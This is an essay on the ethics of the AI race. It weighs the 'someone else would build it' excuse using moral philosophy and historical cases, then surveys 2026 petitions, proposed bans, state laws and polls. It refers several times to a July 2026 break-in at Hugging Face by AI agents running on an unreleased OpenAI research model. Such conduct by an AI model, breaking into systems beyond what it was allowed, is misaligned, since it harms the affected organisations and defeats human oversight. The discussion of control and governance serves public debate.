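The best evidence that the founders were sincere is that they gave their warnings before they started the companies. Legg wrote his thesis before DeepMind existed, Altman published his essay before OpenAI did, and Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before founding Anthropic. None of them had a chatbot to promote at the time. But being frightened of AI was also a good way to raise money from a small group of rich people to build it. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who worried about extinction, invested in DeepMind early on and led Anthropic's first round of funding in 2021. Altman could also be flippant about the danger. In 2015 he told an audience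 that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

Actions that cost money are better evidence than early essays. Anthropic's clearest sacrifice came when it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Donald Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. This shows that Anthropic is willing to lose customers over a principle. It is weaker evidence of what the company would give up to reduce the risk of extinction, because the principle concerned how governments use AI and did not require Anthropic to build less of it.

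People can also be sincere and still believe what suits them. Each founder has concluded that the world is safer if he runs a leading AI company, and most of them have become billionaires by doing so. People in that position should probably trust their own reasoning less than usual.

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but he points out that Amodei, who is asking everyone to slow down, is ahead of his competitors and was about to sell shares. Karpf thinks sincerity is the wrong thing to argue about. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, he argues, the industry should not be left to police itself, and Amodei should not set the pace.

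## Is it an excuse that someone else would build them?

A developer could be sincere about the dangers and still be wrong to build the machines. The usual defence is the replaceability argument, that doing something risky is excusable because someone else would do it anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover pointed out in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) that this would also excuse hired killers and people who run gas chambers, since there is always somebody else willing to do it. Hardly anyone accepts the argument in those cases, but it is surprisingly hard to refute, because the person who makes it is often right that someone else would step in.

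### George's job

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams invented the best-known test case. In it, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he has small children, and he can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a keener man who will push the research faster.

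If only results count, George should take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would come more slowly. Williams thinks this is wrong, arguing that we have a special responsibility for what we do ourselves that we don't have for what other people do. If George has built his life around opposing such weapons, Williams thinks it is absurd to demand that he set this aside because of what a stranger would do in his place.

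Williams thinks results can still outweigh other considerations. In his companion case, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and the captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one. Williams supposes that Jim probably should, though he denies that this is obvious. He adds that if Jim refused and the captain said Jim had left him no alternative, the captain would be lying. An AI company that says its rivals leave it no alternative is making the same kind of claim as the captain.

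George would reduce the harm by working more slowly than the man he replaced. The founder of an AI company who hopes to influence the industry by leading it has to work at least as fast as everyone else. This is like George taking the job and trying to make the world's best nerve gas so that other laboratories would copy his safety rules. But AI, unlike nerve gas, might cure a great many people.

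### Many hands

Glover looks for an answer in consequences that people overlook. A chemist who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful research, which the keen rival would probably not have done. His refusal may influence his colleagues a little, and refusals can encourage further refusals. He can also campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job meaning to work slowly, he has to deceive his employer every day, and the habit of deceit may spread to the rest of his life. But Glover admits that an obscure chemist with a large family and no other prospects might still do more good by accepting.

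People also say that their own part is too small to matter. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of 100 plates, so that no bandit noticeably harms any villager. The villagers go just as hungry, and Glover concludes that each bandit has still done a hundredth of the total harm.

*Making No Difference* (2019), a set of Pomona College class notes on the essay, records a student's objection that some shares really are tiny, such as one person's part in the smog of Los Angeles. That is fair, but a small fraction of an enormous harm may still be large. If 5,000 employees together added one percentage point to the chance of killing eight billion people, each employee's share would be 16,000 expected deaths.

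Harms that would happen anyway are harder to deal with. Derek Parfit imagined two men who shoot him at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither man makes any difference. In 1984 Parfit thought they acted wrongly because of what they did together. He said the same of a case, retold in the New Statesman, in which a thousand torturers each press a button that makes a thousand victims' pain imperceptibly worse.

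Parfit took this back in *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft arguing that we can always judge each person by the effects he had reason to expect. A man who shoots without knowing about the other gunman expects to kill. If the two agreed beforehand to shoot, each acted wrongly in agreeing, because he made it likely that the other would shoot. If each is practically sure that the other will shoot regardless, Parfit advises each to hold back if doing so alone would do no harm, in case the other holds back too. If holding back alone would make things worse, each has to judge what the other will do.

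AI companies say that a careful company that stopped alone would make things worse by leaving the lead to careless ones. They may be right, but they can't be sure what their rivals will do, and they also influence it. A chief executive who announces that superintelligence is inevitable gives every rival a reason to carry on, but could instead encourage them to stop by publicly offering to stop if they do.

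### An invented example

In an invented example, the chance of disaster is 10% if the careful newcomer leads and 20% if its rivals do, and the newcomer has a 30% chance of leading. Joining cuts the total risk from 20% to 17%, but if it also causes haste that adds 4 points, the risk rises to 21%. Joining therefore lowers the risk only if haste adds less than 3 points, which is the newcomer's chance of leading multiplied by its 10-point advantage in safety. If "disaster" means that everyone dies, a rise from 20% to 21% means about 80 million more expected deaths.

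The newcomer could easily fall short of those 3 points. If it overrates its own carefulness and its true risk is 17%, joining lowers the total risk by only 0.9 points. Even if it judges its own risk correctly, it may displace a careful rival instead of a reckless one. Suppose the two existing companies are equally likely to lead, and the careful one has a 15% risk and the reckless one 25%. If the newcomer takes its whole 30% chance of leading from the careful company, the total risk falls only to 18.5%. This could well happen, because a company that advertises its carefulness will attract staff and money from other careful companies.

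People who stay out can also do something else, as Glover's chemist could. If the newcomer could cut every rival's risk from 20% to 16% by using its staff and money for safety research and campaigns for better laws, it should stay out even if joining would not make anyone hurry.

### What earlier races suggest

There are no real figures on this, but the history of the atomic bomb offers some evidence. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* describes how Leo Szilard, who had the idea for the bomb, made great efforts to get the research done. He was afraid that Germany would build one first, but Germany was hardly racing and never came close. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, he left the American project, and he was practically the only scientist who did. After Germany surrendered, some physicists wondered whether to stop, but Robert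 Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, argued for continuing. The American work then helped the Soviet Union catch up, because the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied an American design that spies had passed on.

Something similar happened with missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was far ahead. A year later it had about four long-range missiles ready to launch, while America had dozens.

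The comparison with AI has limits. Governments built the bomb in secret, for a war, and it had only one use. AI companies sell their models, so each can see roughly how far its rivals have got, and the leading American ones are rarely more than a few months apart. The companies are therefore much less likely than Szilard was to be wrong about whether they are in a race. They also have a better reason to continue than Oppenheimer had in the summer of 1945, since AI has large benefits. But they could repeat his colleagues' mistake of carrying on out of habit after their original reason has gone.

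*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) uses a mathematical model to show that adding teams to a race can make disaster more likely, and so can letting teams know how close their rivals are. These results only follow from the model's assumptions, but the second is worrying because the AI industry publishes its test scores.

Evidence from AI itself is limited and mixed. Anthropic held back the first Claude, which gained the world only a few months, but OpenAI's rush to release ChatGPT did speed up Google. Rivals have also copied some of Anthropic's safety policies, though mostly ones that required little sacrifice.

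If any one developer stopped now, somebody else would probably still build superintelligence. That was less certain in 2015, when DeepMind had few serious competitors, and each company founded since then has made it more likely. The excuse is valid only if joining the race lowered the risk, and nobody has shown that it did.

### Consent, profit and complicity

Even a company that lowered the total risk would be exposing billions of people to danger without asking them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be overridden when the risk is part of a fair system that works to their advantage. Drivers also endanger pedestrians without asking them, but pedestrians accept this partly because they too ride in cars and get their food by lorry. A farmer in Malawi would die in an AI catastrophe as surely as a shareholder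 in San Francisco would, but she has no shares in the company and no vote in the country that regulates it.

The size of the risk also matters. Before the first atomic test, physicists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have called off the work if the chance had been worse than about three in a million. Colleagues said their calculations had ruled out such a fire entirely. Dario Amodei's lowest figure for the chance of AI destroying humanity, 10%, is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

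A developer can reply that its rivals endanger the farmer anyway, and that she would surely agree to its work if that lowered her risk from 20% to 17%. Doctors use much the same reasoning to treat unconscious patients, but the farmer is awake and can be asked. Jim could see the captives begging him to accept the captain's offer, whereas the public has given no developer a comparable sign of consent. Presuming consent is a reasonable stopgap in an emergency, but it becomes harder to justify with every year in which a company could have asked and didn't.

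Replaceability might excuse building a dangerous machine without entitling the builder to a fortune from it. Suppose a crowd is looting a shop and will empty it whatever you do. If you take a television, the owner is no worse off than he would have been, but you still have to give it back. Most people would let George keep his salary, though. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which partly answers the objection to profiting. It would be a better answer if the money went to the people they put at risk, or if someone else chose where it went.

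The last objection is that some things are wrong to take part in, even if someone else would do them. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a simple, brave man could let the lie come into the world, but not through him. A United Nations tribunal faced the question in the case of Dražen Erdemović, a young soldier in the Bosnian Serb army who shot about 70 unarmed men near Srebrenica in July 1995. He said that his commanders would have killed him if he had refused, and that the victims would have died anyway. In 1997 the judges ruled three to two that such a threat could not fully excuse killing innocent people. One of the dissenters, Antonio Cassese, thought it might if the victims were certain to die regardless. Erdemović was eventually sentenced to five years in prison.

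Glover is suspicious of people who are too protective of their own virtue. He retells a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which an angel uses an onion, the only thing a wicked old woman ever gave away, to pull her out of a burning lake. When other sinners grab it, she kicks them off, shouting that the onion is hers, and the onion breaks.

If a company really could lower the chance of extinction by 3 percentage points, its founders would have an excuse for building the machines, because refusing would mean valuing their own clean hands above 240 million expected lives. Williams's objection is stronger for an ordinary chemist, whose refusal changes little, than for someone whose refusal would change a great deal. But the excuse depends on the founders being right about the 3 points. If their company raised the total risk of extinction, they would have no excuse, and they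 would also have imposed that risk without consent and made money from it.

### Scientists who refused

Norbert Wiener designed a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the war, according to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. When a researcher at an aircraft company later asked him for a copy of one of his wartime papers, for work on guided missiles, he refused in an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). He thought such missiles could only "kill foreign civilians indiscriminately". He admitted that the company could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort, so his protest was only "pro forma". Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in a Trotskyist newspaper, called the refusal honourable but of limited use.

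Wiener's stand did nothing to stop missiles, but because he was famous, it did have the kind of effect on others that Glover describes. Strand's *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut* recounts that Wiener made national news by cancelling a talk at a military-funded conference, and that his stand inspired one of Vonnegut's stories.

In the same year, Wiener made the replaceability argument himself. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, he wrote that scientists who suppressed the new field would only hand it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". AI companies make a very similar argument, but Wiener drew nearly the opposite conclusion about his own work. He thought scientists should explain the danger to the public and keep to subjects far from war and exploitation, such as physiology. So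 you can believe a technology is inevitable without concluding that you should lead its development.

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, thought that computers should never do some work. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, says the book is about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only people ought to do. If giving a computer such a task is wrong in itself, it is no excuse that someone else would do it.

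Weizenbaum had trouble saying which tasks these were. One of his tests was whether the idea would disgust any civilised person, as he thought connecting an animal's brain to a computer would. The education writer Stephen Downes finds this the weaker part of the argument, and it looks weaker still now that brain implants let some paralysed people type. Weizenbaum's other test was whether a project would have irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee, without meeting a pressing need that nothing else could meet. He applied it to speech recognition, which has turned out to be mostly harmless and useful, but it fits superintelligence much better.

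The University of St Andrews lecture slides *Computer Power and Human Reason* also summarise a story he told about trying to do a bad thing in a better way. Scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam thought moral objections would not be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. The military adopted the mines and kept bombing. A careful company that joins a race may likewise add to what its rivals are doing instead of replacing it.

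In 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for "relinquishment", or giving up certain research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He wanted scientists to take something like the Hippocratic oath, and inspectors to check that nobody cheated. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the technologies were inevitable and that the way to deal with them was through ethical guidelines and oversight.

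Joy's best precedent, America's decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons without waiting for anyone else, shows that a country can give up a dangerous technology. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. America probably lost little, because it had other ways to deter an attack. Joy also thought tiny self-replicating machines were quite likely within 20 years, but they have not arrived. People who give up research because of forecasts like these will sometimes give up something harmless.

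Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks led to today's models, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", as Fortune (2023) reported. In his case this is probably true, since several people independently discovered the method of training networks that made him famous. He also has a better excuse that nobody founding an AI company today can use, since hardly anyone in the 1980s could have foreseen where the work would lead.

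### Founders, employees and investors

Founders are the hardest people to replace. They decide whether the race has another competitor and how fast that competitor moves, so they owe everyone else some evidence that joining lowers the risk. They could publish their estimates of the danger with and without their company, let people with no stake in the company check those estimates, and say in advance what result would make them stop. Anthropic has said it would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible, but it would make that judgment itself.

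Employees are easier to replace, though not as easy as they might think. When someone turns down a job, the employer has to offer slightly more to fill it and so hires slightly fewer people. If employers and workers respond equally strongly to pay, each refusal reduces the number employed by about half a person. The best researchers are even harder to replace. In 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which no company would offer to people who were easy to replace.

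One resignation may only pass the job to someone else. Science for Peace, a Canadian group, warns that a scientist's responsibility goes beyond making sure that someone else's name is on the work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse, and the software company Palantir later took over the work. Employees have more power when they act together against their own company. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Employees could presumably make the same threat to demand a safety measure.

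What an employee works on matters too. Someone who makes models more capable can justify her work only if the founder's whole argument is right, whereas a safety researcher whose methods every company can use may lower the risk whichever company leads. The safety researcher also makes her employer look more responsible than it may be, so she should be ready to say publicly when it ignores her.

For investors, the strength of this excuse depends on when they invest. Someone who buys existing shares in a large AI company on the stock market pays another shareholder, and a different buyer would have paid almost the same price. The excuse almost fully answers the charge that this buyer increased the risk, but it does not answer the objection about profit. People who fund a new developer in its first year have a much weaker excuse, because without their money it might never start. Their responsibility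 is close to the founders', and they also have their best chance at that stage to insist on conditions, such as giving an outside body the power to halt training.

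## What responsibility falls on governments and the public?

Founders, employees and investors can each say that stopping alone would change little. A law that bound every developer would remove that excuse, because nobody who obeyed it would fall behind a rival. Only governments can pass such a law, so they bear part of the responsibility for a dangerous race.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI race to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners would both be better off if both kept quiet, but each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does. AI companies are in this position only if each would keep racing after its rivals had stopped, and some of them say they wouldn't. The legal site Lawfare quotes a leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the front "also did so in a verifiable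 manner". A government can send inspectors to confirm that each company has stopped, which is mainly what the companies need if they mean this. If they don't, the government also needs to penalize those that keep racing.

American antitrust law may prevent companies from even voluntarily agreeing to slow down, since its main purpose is to stop competitors from colluding. In 1969, the government sued the big American carmakers for jointly delaying equipment that would have reduced smog. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust cases may deter AI companies from cooperating on safety even when it would clearly help. Legislators could exempt agreements that protect the public, but they would have to word the exemption so that it didn't also cover agreements like the carmakers'.

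The race does not completely excuse the companies. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI does not believe it is "locked in a race" that prevents it from slowing down. If he is right, OpenAI can do a good deal before any government acts.

Governments can make the same excuse as the companies, because an American law would not bind China and there is no world legislature to pass one for both countries. But nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese, so an agreement between the two governments would cover most of the problem.

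### Who has asked for what

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns about risks from powerful technologies, published the Superintelligence Statement, the first and most demanding of the big petitions. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety reports that more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and well-known figures from the left and the right. The text does not specify who would decide whether scientists agreed, or how anyone would enforce the ban.

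On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published a much milder statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 signatories were anonymous. The signatories asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder points out that they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

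This wording let people with very different views sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes one signatory at OpenAI who opposes stopping and another who thinks the world may soon want an indefinite ban. By a rough count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

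Nate Soares thought the statement far too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of killing everyone, somebody would close it immediately. The comparison is fair about the size of the danger, but a bridge has an owner who can close it, and the signatories complained that nobody can yet do this for AI. Other critics, summarised by The AI Daily Brief, replied that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. Altman also told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, so a company the government might regulate influenced what its employees asked the government to do.

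Five state legislators then called on all the leading developers to set up a pacing agreement at once, "jointly negotiated and independently verifiable by third parties", in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, dated September 3 (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They turned to the companies because, they wrote, AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond, though they did not want the agreement to replace laws. The employees had turned to the government because they thought companies could not coordinate, and both groups were probably right about the limits of their own institutions.

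Company leaders made more detailed requests the same month. On September 9, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national rules. These would include common tests, independent assessments, incident reports and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. A few days later, Amodei called for a slowdown. He wrote that he did not mean halting training, and that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors governments sometimes place inside banks.

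ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the same commitment on evaluators, but that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. His opposition shows the limits of a voluntary agreement, because the companies that joined would still have to worry about a rich competitor that hadn't.

On September 23 Altman asked the UN Security Council for common standards for testing models, assessing their risks and keeping them under human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and check compliance. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also wanted rapid reporting of incidents and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share them. He said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether estimated at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should train a model only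 if they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control.

Taken literally, the remark about risk would rule out much of OpenAI's work, since no developer has shown that its work is free of such risk. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models within about a week of calling for a slower pace. Donald Trump had told the UN the day before that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, so Altman was asking the Council for something his own government opposed.

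Amodei makes the most specific request for legislation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026. He wants the government to regulate the most capable models somewhat as it regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, or have it withdrawn. Altman made a broadly similar appeal to G7 leaders that month, telling them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance*.

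Testing a model before its release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because most of those agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The evaluators that Amodei proposed in September would help more, since they would also examine how a company trains its models. (OpenAI's November proposal for shared limits on superintelligence still lacks anyone to enforce it, as Constantin noted.)

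### The proposed ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. It has not become law. Their summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes four main measures:

- Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence.
- Advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models.
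- The agency would monitor AI systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.
- People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", presumably meaning that a court would dissolve them.

Under Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, the United States would also seek agreements to prevent its development elsewhere. Sanders says the bill would make companies keep their promises. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, points out that Meta and OpenAI had both said they would halt development of systems they could not make safe.

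The main objection is that the definition is too broad. The summary counts a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) argues that this would outlaw systems people already use. That seems right given the summary's wording. Current models match most people at translation, programming, mathematics and many other tasks, and the definition does not specify which people or how many tasks. The usual definition of superintelligence sets a far higher bar.

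A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". This is much closer to what people fear, but it is hard to test for safely, and a prosecutor would have to prove that a system could overthrow the government even though it had never tried.

Drafters could fix some of this by having the new agency publish specific tests, so that developers would know before training a model what it must not be able to do. Sanders's earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), avoided the problem by regulating buildings. Proposed in March 2026, it would have stopped the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Inspectors can easily recognise a data centre, but companies could have kept training models in the ones they already had.

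In November, Casar called for the next Congress to make a narrower law a priority, one that would ban recursive self-improvement, according to Reason. The ban would target the process that might make everything else happen too fast to control, and it would not require comparing machines with people. But this law, too, would have to define what it prohibits. If it covered only systems that design their successors with no human help, a company could comply by having one employee approve whatever the machine proposed. If it covered any AI that helps build better AI, every leading developer would already be in violation.

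Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) said it was unclear how much support the ban would get. It also noted that Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both opposed data centres, so the issue does not divide neatly by party.

### The laws already in force

Existing laws require much less. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has its strictest rules for developers that train very large models and have revenues above $500 million a year. Such a developer must:

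- publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, meaning roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, and then follow it
- publish a report on each new model by the time it is released, including a summary of its risk assessments
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger
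- refrain from punishing employees who report serious dangers.

The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. OpenAI, which supports all three, says they emphasise transparency, public reporting, protection for whistleblowers and enforceable accountability.

The California law requires each developer to follow its own plan, but lets the developer decide what the plan contains. The developer may later weaken the plan if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic made a similar change to its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The law also counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, so the break-in at Hugging Face may not have qualified on that ground. Lehane now supports requiring developers to warn any organisation whose systems their models break into.

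The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market. But the Commission cannot stop an American company from building the model and using it in the United States.

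### Acting early or waiting

People who want strong rules now argue that some of the harms would be irreversible. Legislators usually learn from disasters. For example, ships carried too few lifeboats until governments changed the rules after the *Titanic* sank. This approach would not work if a disaster left nobody able to change the rules.

If governments wait for clear evidence before they start writing a law, the law can take years more to come into force. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Between those dates, ChatGPT was released and became one of the most widely used products in the world.

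In September 2025, before he joined OpenAI, Dean Ball made the best case for waiting to regulate. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%. But he worried that early rules are hard to undo and might solve the wrong problem. For example, rules against rogue machines might make it harder to release open models, which anyone can download and run. If the real danger turned out to be that a few companies had too much power, those rules would have weakened one of the best defences against it.

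Ball also expected interest groups to capture any central AI regulator and use it to protect jobs and profits. He thought governments need more confidence in a prediction than private individuals do, because governments impose their bets on millions of people.

The European example also supports Ball. The Commission's 2021 proposal focused on other kinds of AI and contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, because hardly anyone drafting it expected them to matter so much. Starting early gave Europe a law sooner, but legislators had to add those rules later.

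The concern that rules could entrench big companies is valid, even if it can also serve as an excuse for avoiding them, because ten lawyers cost a start-up a much larger share of its budget than they cost Google. Lehane therefore wants the rules to apply only to the few richest and most advanced developers, which is roughly how California's revenue threshold works.

Open models are harder to regulate. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) describes a July letter in which 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, argued that closed models are not inherently safe. He reads it as an attempt to prevent government limits on open models. Open models spread power more widely, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A limit on dangerous abilities would therefore fail unless it eventually applied to open models too.

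The strongest reason for caution is that the state could abuse its power. A government that can block any model could punish a company for its politics, or keep the best systems for its own use. A ruler who used AI to watch everyone might never have to face another election, which would be harder to undo than a bad law. But American officials already have much informal power over developers. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a security risk after the company refused some military uses of its models, and Axios describes the Trump administration as taking on an "unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper" since Anthropic revealed what its Mythos model could do. A statute could limit that power. Amodei wants officials to be able to block models only for the four dangers he lists, with protections against political favouritism. Those protections would work only if courts were willing to enforce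 them.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Even in 2025 Ball supported transparency rules, whistleblower protections and SB 53, since these would help in almost any future. In July 2026 he signed the employees' statement, saying he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for it "would be negligent". That fits his earlier view, because preparing a way to slow down does not commit anyone to using it.

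They still disagree about when to use it. Governments could settle part of this in advance by naming the evidence that would trigger a slowdown, such as a second break-in on the scale of July's or a measured jump in how much AI research machines do unaided. Agreeing on such a trigger would be easier now than after a disaster has begun, when each company and country will know what it would lose by stopping.

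### What the public wants

Polls have found that large majorities of Americans favour caution, though the wording affects the results. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should prioritise keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this meant developing AI more slowly, or developing AI as quickly as possible, even if this meant fewer rules. Of these, 80% chose keeping the rules and 9% chose speed.

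In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Of these, 58% were more worried about too little regulation and 21% about too much. AI experts answered similarly, with 56% more worried about too little.

In a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute had a stake in the answer because it also wrote the Superintelligence Statement. Few people will say they want a machine before anyone has shown that it is safe.

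Gallup's question is the most useful of the three because it includes a downside, though people might answer differently if that downside were a delay in a cancer drug or a Chinese lead in AI. All three polls also predate the break-in at Hugging Face and this autumn's advances in mathematics. They covered only Americans, although everyone else would share the risk.

A senator can ignore a Gallup poll in which most people want strict AI rules if he expects them to vote on the price of petrol instead. The public's own responsibility therefore lies in how it votes. A single vote changes very little, as does one engineer's resignation, but American voters together can change the government that regulates most of the leading developers. A farmer in Malawi has no such power and so bears almost none of the responsibility.

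Voters also need to know what they are voting on. People are not to blame for failing to stop something they could not have known about, and AI companies hold much of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative about the speed of Anthropic's research. Laws that force developers to disclose such information would give people a fairer chance to decide, and people would then bear more responsibility if they didn't.
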